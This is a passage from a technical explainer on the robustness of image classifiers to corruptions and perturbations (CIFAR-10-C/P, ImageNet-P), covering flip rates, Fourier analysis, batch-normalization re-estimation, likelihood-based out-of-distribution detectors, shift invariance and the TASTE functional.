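| Translate | Previous frame | 11.0% | 6.9% |
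| Rotate | Previous frame | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Tilt | Previous frame | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Scale | Previous frame | 23.5% | 15.6% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich published most of the ResNet-18 results as rounded percentages of AlexNet's, so the values in the last column are accurate only to about 0.2 points. The rows are also hard to compare because noise has its own formula, and one step of scaling may not be as large a change as one step of tilting. The table therefore does not show that networks handle tilt better than scale in general.

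Networks that were more accurate on corruptions were not always more stable on perturbations. VGG-19, a 19-layer network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, had a worse mean corruption error than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). Multiscale networks, which process an image at several resolutions, did better than ResNet-50 on corruptions but not noticeably better on perturbations.

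Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and variance during training. Adding it to VGG-19 improved the mean corruption error from 88.9 to 81.6, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that it made the network more robust to corruptions but less robust to perturbations. Whether it reduced robustness to perturbations depends on the measure. The order of the network's top five predictions became less steady, with the mean top-5 distance rising from 78.6 to 80.5, but its top prediction became slightly steadier, with the mean flip rate falling from 66.9 to 65.1.

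Averaging over all ten perturbations also obscures differences between kinds of perturbation. With batch normalization, the top-5 distance improved for both types of noise and for motion blur, but got worse for all four geometric perturbations. The distance for translation changed most, from 53 to 61.

Some changes improved both properties. Larger networks generally did better on each, and ResNeXt-101 had a mean flip rate of 43.2, compared with 58.0 for ResNet-50. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial attacks that other researchers had already broken, cut the mean flip probability by 41% on a version of the dataset with smaller images.

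In the AugMix paper later that year, Hendrycks and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50's mean flip rate from 57.2 to 37.4. The leaderboard on the project page has only three entries: AugMix, the ordinary ResNet-50, and a method that smooths a network's features before shrinking them (51.2).

### Results on CIFAR-10-P

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested several training methods on CIFAR-10-P itself. These are their results for a ResNeXt-29:

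| Training | What it does | Error on clean images | Mean flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Crops and mirrors images | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Cutout | Hides part of each image | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Mixup | Blends two images | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| AugMix | Mixes altered copies of an image | 4.2% | 1.5% |

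In this table, CutMix has the lowest error on clean images but the highest flip probability, so accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to stability. Adversarial training made the network more stable but more than tripled its error rate. AugMix improved stability with almost no change in clean accuracy. This held across four types of network, where the mean flip probability fell from 4.3% to 1.6%.

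AugMix has an advantage on this test because it trains with rotation and translation, two of the ten perturbations. This overlap cannot explain the whole gain. On ImageNet-P, AugMix cut the flip rate by about 40% for rotation and translation, and by 52% for motion blur, which it does not use in training. Its training loss probably helps too, since it rewards consistent predictions and flip probability measures something similar.

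An experiment by Mitra and colleagues in 2026 shows that stability can mislead, because predictions can become steadier while accuracy falls. They tested a cascade in which a small network classifies an image if its highest class probability is at least 0.7, and otherwise passes the image to a ResNet-18. On the perturbation sequences, the cascade's accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%, but they report that its predictions flipped 9% less often for noise and 67% less often for weather. The share of images passed to the ResNet-18 fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, so the cascade relied more on the weaker network.

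The exact reductions in flips are hard to interpret because Mitra and colleagues do not explain what baseline they used. A sequence of identical clean frames would normally produce no flips, so there would be nothing to reduce. The fall in accuracy does not depend on that baseline.

### What is lost when frames are pooled

Kozyra and Reinert include CIFAR-10-P in their tests of OOD detectors. Such tests usually use AUROC, which compares two sets of detector scores and ignores the order of the frames. A study that computes AUROC over all the frames together treats them as separate images and discards the sequence, which was the point of the dataset's design.

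Suppose two detectors flag any image with a detector score of at least 5, and give these invented scores to six frames of a rotation sequence:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Detector B | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Both detectors give the same six scores, in different orders, and each flags three frames. If they also agree on the clean images, they get the same AUROC and FPR95. But as the rotation grows, detector A switches once, from accepting to flagging, while detector B changes its decision at every step. Applying the flip formula to these decisions would give 1/5 for A and 5/5 for B.

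Pooling also hides how much an image has to change before a detector responds. In a rotation sequence, the second frame is almost identical to the first, while the last is rotated much further. A middling AUROC could come from a detector that misses the early frames and detects the late ones, or from one that responds weakly to all of them.

The frames in a noise sequence are unordered, but pooling them discards the pairing between each noisy frame and its clean original. Pooling can also put the clean first frame among the OOD images. With 30 frames per sequence, a detector that ranked every noisy image above every clean one would then get an AUROC of about 0.98 rather than 1, because the clean first frames are no different from the ID images.

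The same issue arises when researchers pool the frames to measure accuracy. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained many networks and examined which properties, measured before testing, predict the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on CIFAR-10-P. They describe their pooled results as compact summaries because the frames form ordered sequences and are not independent images. Reporting results separately for each perturbation and frame number would preserve more information about a detector, including when it starts to respond.

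## How do corruptions change the low-level statistics of an image?

Most of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C change an image's low-level statistics, which are properties a program can compute from the pixel values without identifying what the picture shows. The simplest are the mean, which measures the image's brightness, and the variance, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. Power at each spatial frequency separates the spread that comes from broad areas of light and dark from the spread that comes from fine detail.

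The discrete Fourier transform rewrites each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image as a sum of 1,024 wave patterns. Low-frequency waves capture gradual changes across the picture, such as from bright sky to dark ground, while high-frequency waves capture changes from one pixel to the next, such as in fur and at sharp edges. The power at a frequency is the squared size of its wave, and with suitable scaling the powers at all frequencies above zero add up to the variance of the pixel values. In photographs, most of the power is at low frequencies.

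### Noise, blur, contrast and brightness

If an image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, their variance is 0.0625. Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.10, so it adds 0.01 to the variance, an increase of 16%. The noise has equal power at all frequencies. Its power is small compared with the photograph's at low frequencies, but can be many times larger at high frequencies, where the photograph has little.

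Blur mainly reduces an image's high-frequency power. Defocus blur at severity 5 averages each pixel with its eight neighbours, which multiplies the amplitude of a wave running straight across the image by (1 + 2cos 2πf)/3, where f is the number of cycles per pixel. A wave with one cycle across the image keeps 97% of its power, one that alternates from pixel to pixel keeps 11%, and one that repeats every three pixels disappears.

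Reducing contrast by a factor c multiplies every difference from the mean by c, so the variance and the power at every frequency above zero are multiplied by c². At severity 5 the factor is 0.15, so the variance falls from 0.0625 to 0.0014. Adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel changes only the mean, unless the code clips some values at the maximum of 1.

Other corruptions combine these effects. Fog at severity 5 reduces the photograph's contrast to 40% and adds a cloud pattern with most of its power at low frequencies. Pixelation removes detail inside small blocks but creates sharp edges between them. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels at random, which can leave an image jagged rather than smooth.

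### The Fourier analysis

These differences help to explain why training that helps with one corruption can hurt with another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, subtracted each clean image from its corrupted copy and computed the Fourier transform of the difference. They then measured what fraction of the difference lay at high frequencies:

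‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

where X is the clean image, C(X) the corrupted one, and H a filter that keeps the 729 highest of the 1,024 frequencies. For noise with equal power everywhere, the expected fraction is 729/1,024, or 71%. For a contrast change, the difference is a scaled copy of the photograph itself (minus its mean), so it has the photograph's own concentration at low frequencies. Fog is also mostly a low-frequency change.

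They trained several copies of a WideResNet-28-10 in different ways. One saw images with added Gaussian noise during training, and another received every image through a low-pass filter, which keeps only the lower frequencies. Accuracy is averaged over the five severities:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
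| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 25 points and lowered it on contrast by the same amount. Yin and colleagues argue that the noise taught the network to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones, which fog and contrast changes disturb. The low-pass filter, which forces the same reliance without noise, produced the same pattern of gains and losses. The team also added single waves of fixed size to 1,000 test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, while the noise-trained one was much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest.

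Frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that had the same average power at each frequency as fog. Accuracy on fog at severity 5 fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although it should have risen if only the power spectrum mattered. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because photographs hold so much of their information at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that the fog corruption also fades the photograph underneath, which added noise does not.

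In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. They measured sensitivity from the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input.

### Re-estimating batch normalization statistics

Low-level changes in the pixels also change the network's internal values. Each layer computes many channels, which are filtered versions of the image. Batch normalization subtracts a mean μ from each channel, divides by a standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network normally uses stored averages from training.

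Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 on clean images, and a loss of contrast shrinks the standard deviation to 1. Normalizing with the stored clean-image values then gives a standard deviation of 0.25, but later layers were trained on inputs with a standard deviation of 1. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation from a batch of corrupted images restores the normalized standard deviation to 1, without using labels or changing any weights.

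Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C. They gave a ResNet-50 batches of images that all had the same corruption at the same severity. With statistics from all 50,000 images of a condition, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and the mean corruption error (AlexNet = 100) fell from 76.7 to 62.2. For small batches they mixed the stored and new values:

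μ = N/(N + n) · μ_stored + n/(N + n) · μ_new,

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how many images' worth of weight the stored values get. With N = 16, even a single test image lowered the error to about 71. Without the stored values, it took around eight images to do better than no adaptation at all.

Re-estimation works on CIFAR-10-C too. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) re-estimated the statistics of eight networks from 32 corrupted images. A ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.3%, and the smallest gain, for a ResNet-20, was about five points. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) found that the values in a ResNet-20's channels moved outside their training range on CIFAR-10-C, and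 that re-estimation largely brought them back. Correcting only the last normalization layer made the network worse than no correction, which suggests that the mismatch builds up from layer to layer.

Corrupted images must retain much of the information needed to recognise them, since the same weights can use it after a change of scale and offset. However, half of the ImageNet-C images are still misclassified after this adaptation.

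Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a WideResNet-28-10 on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, in batches of 200. At severity 5, re-estimation raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%. Averaged over severities, the gain was 26 points for noise, 14 for blur, 7 for digital corruptions and 5 for weather, where the network was already fairly accurate. Re-estimation reduced accuracy in a few conditions, mostly mild brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur, where there was hardly any shift to correct. TENT, a popular method that also adjusts some weights during testing, gained 13.3 points on average, compared with 12.2 for re-estimation alone.

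Re-estimating the statistics depends on the images in a batch sharing one kind of corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, it lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues still found some benefit with up to 19 corruptions mixed, but they measured how well the network's probabilities matched its accuracy. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) also warns that re-estimation can backfire when a batch mixes sources. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, calls the reliance on batch size at test time unrealistic; 200 images is a common choice for CIFAR-10-C. Mixing the stored and new statistics helps with this. In *SPeaR* (2026), an equal mix gave the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C at every batch size from 4 to 256.

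Re-estimation seems unnecessary for networks trained on far more data. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images gained almost nothing from it, and a larger version got slightly worse. Re-estimation also doesn't help when the test photographs are new but uncorrupted. It lowered the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set.

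The stored statistics are useful for OOD detection. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between them and the statistics of a corrupted set correlates with the error rate, so a large distance suggests a high error rate even when there are no labels. Re-estimating the statistics removes much of this difference, so a detector that uses an adapted network's features should be worse at telling a uniformly corrupted batch from a clean one.

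### Why damage can raise the likelihood

A likelihood detector, which flags images with a low log p(x), works for damage that lowers the density, but some corruptions raise it.

A simple model makes the reason visible. Rescale the d = 3,072 pixel values so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and model them as independent Gaussian variables. Then

log p(x) = −½ Σᵢ xᵢ² − (d/2) log 2π.

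The second term is the same for every image, so only the first, quadratic term affects how images compare. Its expected value on clean images is −½ × 3,072 = −1,536. Cutting contrast to c = 0.3 multiplies every xᵢ² by 0.09, which raises the expected value to about −138. On average, the low-contrast image therefore gets a higher likelihood than a clean one. The most likely image is a uniform grey, with a quadratic term of 0, although no training photograph looks like that.

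Noise that adds 16% to the variance instead lowers the expected value of the quadratic term to about −1,782. The term has a standard deviation of about 39 on clean images, so the noisy images lie about six standard deviations below the clean average, and the low-contrast images about 36 above it. A detector that flags only low values would catch nearly all the noisy images and almost none of the low-contrast ones.

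Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are correlated, so a better model would give each frequency its own variance. Every frequency's expected contribution on clean images is then −½. Suppose a low frequency has a variance of 10, a high one has a variance of 0.01, and noise adds 0.16 to each. The low frequency's contribution only falls from −0.50 to −0.51, but the high one's falls to −8.5. Even faint noise is therefore easy to detect. If blur removes the high frequency, its contribution rises from −½ to 0, so blurred images get a higher likelihood too.

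Modern generative models can make the same mistake between datasets. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025), a diffusion model (which learns to turn noise into images step by step) trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Detection improved when the likelihood model used a trained classifier's features instead of pixels. This comparison tested a semantic shift, so it does not show how well the feature-based version detects corruptions.

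One remedy is to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. This is the idea behind typicality: a sample from a distribution usually has a log likelihood near the average, not near the maximum. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies it to diffusion models. For a single image, the detector score is

h(x) = | −log p(x) − H |,

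where H is the entropy, the expected value of −log p(x) under the model. In the Gaussian example, h is about 246 for the noisy images and about 1,398 for the low-contrast ones, but typically only a few dozen for clean images, so the detector would flag both kinds of damage. The paper reports large improvements on SVHN and on images of a single colour.

### CovariateFlow

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) shows the same failure with real corruptions, using CIFAR-10-C. The paper introduces CovariateFlow, a detector for changes in image quality. CovariateFlow is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps that turns an image into Gaussian noise and makes it possible to calculate the image's density exactly.

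CovariateFlow splits an image x into two parts. A slight Gaussian blur gives the low-frequency part, x_L, and the remainder is the high-frequency part, x_H = x − x_L. The flow then models p(x_H | x_L), the density of the fine detail given the coarse picture. Textures and noise depend on what is in the picture, and conditioning on x_L lets a small model learn this dependence. CovariateFlow has fewer than a million parameters, while GLOW, a standard flow used for comparison, has 44 million.

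Viviers and colleagues trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images and compared the clean test set with each of the 95 corrupted versions. They tried three detector scores. One was the log likelihood. Another was the length of the density gradient, ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖, which they call typicality, although it differs from the entropy test above. The third, the normalized score distance (NSD), combines the two:

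NSD(x) = |(log p(x) − μ_L)/σ_L| + |(‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ − μ_T)/σ_T|,

where μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of the log likelihood on training images, and μ_T and σ_T are those of the gradient length. NSD is large if either quantity is unusual in either direction. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | Log likelihood | Gradient length | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
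| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Snow | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Brightness | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| JPEG | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Fog | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Contrast | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All 19 corruptions | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

The log likelihood behaves much as the Gaussian model predicts. It detects noise perfectly, even at severity 1, but ranks blurred and low-contrast images as more normal than clean ones. This error grows with severity. For contrast, AUROC falls from 0.31 at severity 1 to 0.005 at severity 5. Glass blur behaves like the noise corruptions rather than the other blurs, as its jagged result would suggest. The overall average of 0.58 comes from averaging near-perfect detection of some corruptions with near-perfect reversal of the ranking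 on others, not from weak detection throughout.

Gradient length mostly fails to detect the corruptions that log likelihood detects. In the Gaussian model the gradient is −x, so its length grows with noise and shrinks when contrast falls. The results are consistent with a detector that flags images with short gradients as OOD. For several corruptions the two AUROC values add up to about 1, as they would if one detector score were the other with its sign reversed. Much of NSD's advantage may therefore come from flagging deviations in both directions rather than from adding the gradient. A two-sided test on the log likelihood alone would settle this, but the comparison includes only one-sided tests of each measure.

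NSD raises the average AUROC to 0.75 and improves steadily with severity, from 0.66 to 0.82. Where the log likelihood already did better than chance, NSD lowers the AUROC, from 0.74 to 0.58 for snow and from 0.78 to 0.62 for frost. On JPEG images, NSD is slightly worse than chance.

A flow trained on whole images reached an average of 0.68 with NSD, and one trained only on the high-frequency part reached 0.66. Giving the second flow the low-frequency part, x_L, as context raised its average to 0.75, so the improvement came from conditioning on x_L rather than from removing it.

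Viviers and colleagues' definition of covariate shift fits some corruptions poorly. They define it as a change in p(x_H | x_L) while the distribution of x_L stays about the same, and semantic shift as the reverse. Adding brightness b to every pixel changes x_L to x_L + b and leaves x_H unchanged. By these definitions that is closer to a semantic shift, even though the image still shows the same object. A contrast change scales both parts and fits neither definition well, and fog also changes low frequencies. The definition of covariate shift suits noise and mild blur much better. A detector can still respond to changes outside that definition, as the AUROC of 0.80 for contrast shows.

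The same study also tested a diffusion model by adding noise to an image, letting the model remove it, and measuring how far the result was from the original. Adding very little noise worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.68. This version reached 0.93 for Gaussian noise and 0.71 for Gaussian blur, but only 0.47 for contrast and 0.51 for brightness, perhaps because the model accurately reproduces the wrong overall colours. A variational autoencoder (a model that compresses images and reconstructs them) with an adjustment for image complexity scored 0.97 for pixelation but only 0.11 for Gaussian noise. Viviers and colleagues compared eleven combinations of model and detector score, and every one fell below 0.5 on at least one corruption.

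Kozyra and Reinert's detector TASTE uses publicly released diffusion models. They included CIFAR-10-C in their tests as an example of "low-level covariate shift". That description fits most of the corruptions in the set, but not elastic transformation, which mainly moves pixels and can leave the mean, the variance and much of the power spectrum almost unchanged.

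## Why do shifts, rotations and changes of scale affect a network differently?

Five of the perturbations in CIFAR-10-P are geometric, as is the elastic transformation in CIFAR-10-C. How a classifier responds to them depends largely on its structure and training images.

Let T be a transformation, such as a shift by one pixel to the right. A function F is invariant to T if F(Tx) = F(x) for every image x, and equivariant if F(Tx) = T F(x). The predicted class should be invariant, since moving a frog within the picture doesn't change what it is. Equivariance suits the layers inside the network, because if the frog moves one pixel to the right, the features that respond to it should move with it.

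### Convolution and striding

A convolutional layer slides a small filter of weights w across its input. For a one-dimensional signal x, the output is

y(n) = Σₖ w(k) x(n − k).

If the input shifts by one place, x(n) becomes x(n − 1), and the output becomes Σₖ w(k) x(n − 1 − k). This is y(n − 1), the original output shifted by one place, so convolution is equivariant to translation. For example, a filter that outputs the sum of each value and its left neighbour turns 0,0,1,0,0,0 into 0,0,1,1,0,0, and turns the shifted signal 0,0,0,1,0,0 into 0,0,0,1,1,0.

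Between convolutions, networks apply functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The ReLU acts on each position separately, so it preserves equivariance. Many networks, including ResNets, end by averaging each channel over all positions, which discards information about position. A network with only these layers would be invariant to every shift, apart from effects at the edges of the picture.

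Most networks also shrink the image as they process it, often by keeping only every second position (a stride of two). This saves memory and computation, but the result can change when the image shifts. For example, keeping the first, third and fifth positions of the signal 0,1,0,1,0,1 gives 0,0,0. If the signal shifts by one position and wraps around, it becomes 1,0,1,0,1,0, and the same sampling gives 1,1,1. Averaging at the end of the network cannot undo this difference, because the averages are 0 and 1. A shift of two positions gives 0,0,0 again.

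Each further layer with a stride of two doubles the spacing between the shifts for which the network's structure guarantees the same output. After three such layers, the guarantee covers only shifts by multiples of eight pixels, or one in 64 of the possible shifts in two dimensions. After five, the spacing is 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image.

Engineers call this problem aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully only if there are at least two per cycle of its highest frequency. The signal 0,1,0,1 has the highest possible frequency, with one cycle every two values. Keeping every second value leaves only one sample per cycle, so the signal looks constant.

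In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, moving or resizing each by a single pixel, a change too small for a person to notice. When they cropped the photographs as in training, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for 5% to 14% of them, depending on the network. When they shrank the photographs to about 100 pixels and placed them on a black background, the share rose to as much as 30%. They also trained simple classifiers on the features of intermediate layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction less than 5% of the time, and the share grew with depth, as expected if striding causes the sensitivity.

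Azulay and Weiss made a CIFAR-10 network perfectly shift-invariant by training it without strides, and it was about as accurate as its strided counterpart, at roughly 80%. But networks without strides need far more computation, which makes them impractical for large images.

### Blurring before sampling

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to remove high frequencies before sampling. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, applied this to max-pooling, a common way to shrink an image by keeping the largest value in each small window. Max-pooling the signal 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 in windows of two gives 0,1,0,1, but shifting the signal by one place first changes the result to 1,1,1,1.

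Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, which is equivariant to shifts. The next keeps every other result, which breaks the equivariance. Blurring between the two steps with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ changes the outputs to (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). The two still differ, but their averages are now equal.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network predicts the same class for two differently shifted copies of an image. The strongest blur raised a VGG network's consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% when training included no shifted images, and from 96.6% to 98.8% when it did. Blurring also made a ResNet-50 more stable on ImageNet-P as a whole, so the benefit was not limited to shifts.

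Blurring does not give full invariance to shifts, because the ReLU can undo its effect. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single spike of height 1 at two neighbouring positions. The network blurs the spike with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, keeps every second value, subtracts 5 and applies the ReLU. At one position the kept values are 1, 6 and 1, which become 0, 1 and 0, while at the other they are 4 and 4, which both become 0.

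| Position of the spike | Input | Blurred | Every second value | After subtracting 5 and applying the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth place | 0,0,0,1,0,0,0 | 0,1,4,6,4,1,0 | 0,4,4,0 | 0,0,0,0 |
| Third place | 0,0,1,0,0,0,0 | 1,4,6,4,1,0,0 | 1,6,1,0 | 0,1,0,0 |

The two rows have equal sums until the last step, when only the 6 is large enough to be kept. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on small photographs against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time.

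*Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* later refined the blur with a filter whose strength varies across the picture, and *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* examined whether ordinary networks learn such filters by themselves.

The 2020 filter computes its weights separately for each location. According to the 2021 study, convolutional layers can in principle act as anti-aliasing filters. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) proves that shrinking a feature map by keeping only its low frequencies is equivariant to shifts, but the proof covers only the shrinking step.

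*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) argues that even an ideal low-pass filter does not make the whole network shift-invariant, because a ReLU follows the filter. The paper's method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), needs no such filter. A stride of two can keep either the odd or the even positions, and APS keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares. For 0,1,0,1,0,1, the two candidates are 0,0,0 and 1,1,1. A shift swaps them, but APS keeps 1,1,1 both times.

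They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives its consistency under shifts of up to three pixels:

| Method | Shifts that wrap around | Shifts with black borders | Upside-down images, wrapping around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary striding | 90.9% | 90.8% | not reported |
| Ordinary striding, trained on shifted images | 97.8% | not reported | 84.9% |
| Blur | 98.2% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| APS | 100% | 95.1% | 100% |
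| APS and blur | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

APS reaches 100% even before training, since its invariance comes from the network's structure. This invariance also holds for upside-down images, which look unlike anything in the training set, whereas the invariance gained from blurring or from training on shifted images weakens on them. But with black borders APS does no better than blurring, because a shift then removes some content at one edge and adds black pixels at the other, and the layers spread that difference across the image.

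### Rotation and scale

Ordinary convolution has no built-in equivariance to rotation. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. It responds strongly to a vertical edge between dark and light, but if the picture turns by 90 degrees, the edge becomes horizontal and the response is zero. In general, for a quarter turn R and a filter w,

w ∗ (Rx) = R[(R⁻¹w) ∗ x],

where ∗ is convolution. The response to the turned picture is what a filter turned the other way would have given on the original, turned along with the picture. It equals the turned original response for every picture only if the filter looks the same after a quarter turn, and most learned filters do not.

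Changes of scale cause a similar problem. A three-by-three filter that matches a frog's eye covers only part of the eye when the frog is twice as large. A network can learn separate filters for different angles and sizes. Researchers have also designed networks that handle rotation or scale through their architecture, but a standard ResNet has to learn to recognize rotated and resized objects from its training images.

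Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared shifts and rotations on CIFAR-10 in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They moved images by up to three pixels in each direction or turned them by up to 30 degrees, and filled the gaps with black. To measure worst-case accuracy, they tried 25 shifts or 31 angles on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

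| Training | Clean | Random shift | Worst shift | Random rotation | Worst rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | 90.3% | 82.0% | 46.1% | 69.2% | 18.3% |
| Standard, with random crops | 92.6% | 88.5% | 66.2% | 75.4% | 24.7% |
| Random shifts and rotations | 90.0% | 91.8% | 79.0% | 91.1% | 76.3% |
| Worst of ten shifts and rotations | 91.3% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 92.3% | 81.8% |

The standard network handled shifts much better than rotations, but the two ranges are not equally large, since a 30-degree rotation moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about eight pixels. Training made a bigger difference than the type of movement. When the training images included both shifts and rotations, accuracy was almost the same on random shifts and random rotations.

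Lost content explains only some of these errors. Engstrom and colleagues added a wide black margin around each image so that nothing left the frame, trained new networks on the padded images, and repeated the test. With standard training, worst-case accuracy on shifts rose from 66.2% to 83.4%, but on rotations it fell from 24.7% to 12.4%. Without random crops in training, the margin barely helped with shifts, and worst-case accuracy was 47.9%.

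### How training creates and removes invariances

Augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, teaches a network to give the same answer for every copy. Azulay and Weiss found that this invariance holds mainly for images like those in the training set, where photographers tend to centre their subject and show it at a typical size. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for ImageNet photographs that closely resembled training images, but it changed the prediction nearly 30% of the time for unusual ones. In their CIFAR-10 tests, augmentation helped mainly within the range of sizes it covered.

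Augmentation can also weaken an invariance. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 31 corruptions to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a network further on 30 of them and tested it on the one they had left out. Accuracy rose from 56.3% to 87.4% when the omitted corruption was shifting, but fell from 96.0% to 85.4% when it was rescaling.

Some OOD detectors remove an invariance on purpose. *CSI* (Tack, Mo et al., 2020) builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. The usual alterations include cropping, mirroring and colour changes. CSI adds copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but treats them as different images. It also trains the network to predict each copy's rotation.

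The tests took each CIFAR-10 class in turn as in-distribution and the other nine as OOD. Contrastive learning alone reached a mean AUROC of 0.879. Treating rotated copies as the same image lowered this to 0.765, while CSI raised it to 0.943. Separating the rotated copies without the prediction task gave 0.916, so both the separation and the prediction task helped.

Tack and colleagues chose rotation for CSI because a detector could already distinguish rotated images from originals before any training on rotation. Its AUROC was 0.852 for rotation, compared with 0.760 for blur and 0.744 for noise. They treat rotated images as OOD relative to the originals, whereas AugMix uses rotated copies to teach a classifier to ignore rotation. The best choice also depends on the data. On a dataset of textures, which have no natural upright position, using rotation in CSI made detection worse, while noise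 improved it.

### The TASTE functional

A detector could likewise ignore changes that do not matter to the network, which is the aim of TASTE, the detector by Kozyra and Reinert. Let p be the density of the training data and f one output of the model, such as the probability of the predicted class. TASTE uses the Langevin Stein operator,

L_p f(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output f with respect to the input, the Laplacian Δf is the sum of f's second derivatives with respect to each input coordinate, and ∇log p is the gradient of the log density.

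This quantity has a mean of zero on the training distribution. To see why, write it as

L_p f(x) = ∇·(p(x)∇f(x)) / p(x).

To average over p, we multiply by p(x) and integrate, which gives ∫ ∇·(p∇f) dx. By the divergence theorem, this integral equals the flow of p∇f out through a boundary infinitely far away. The flow is zero if p∇f shrinks fast enough at large distances.

The TASTE functional is the average of the same quantity over a test distribution q:

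S_f(p, q) = E_q[L_p f(X)].

The operator built from q instead of p has a mean of zero under q, so subtracting it changes nothing. The Laplacians cancel, which leaves

S_f(p, q) = −E_q[∇f(X) · ∇log(q(X)/p(X))].

The vector ∇log(q/p) points towards inputs that have become relatively more common in the test data. The functional is therefore minus the inner product of the model's input gradient and this shift. It is large when the data move in a direction that changes the output, and zero when the gradient and the shift are at right angles everywhere.

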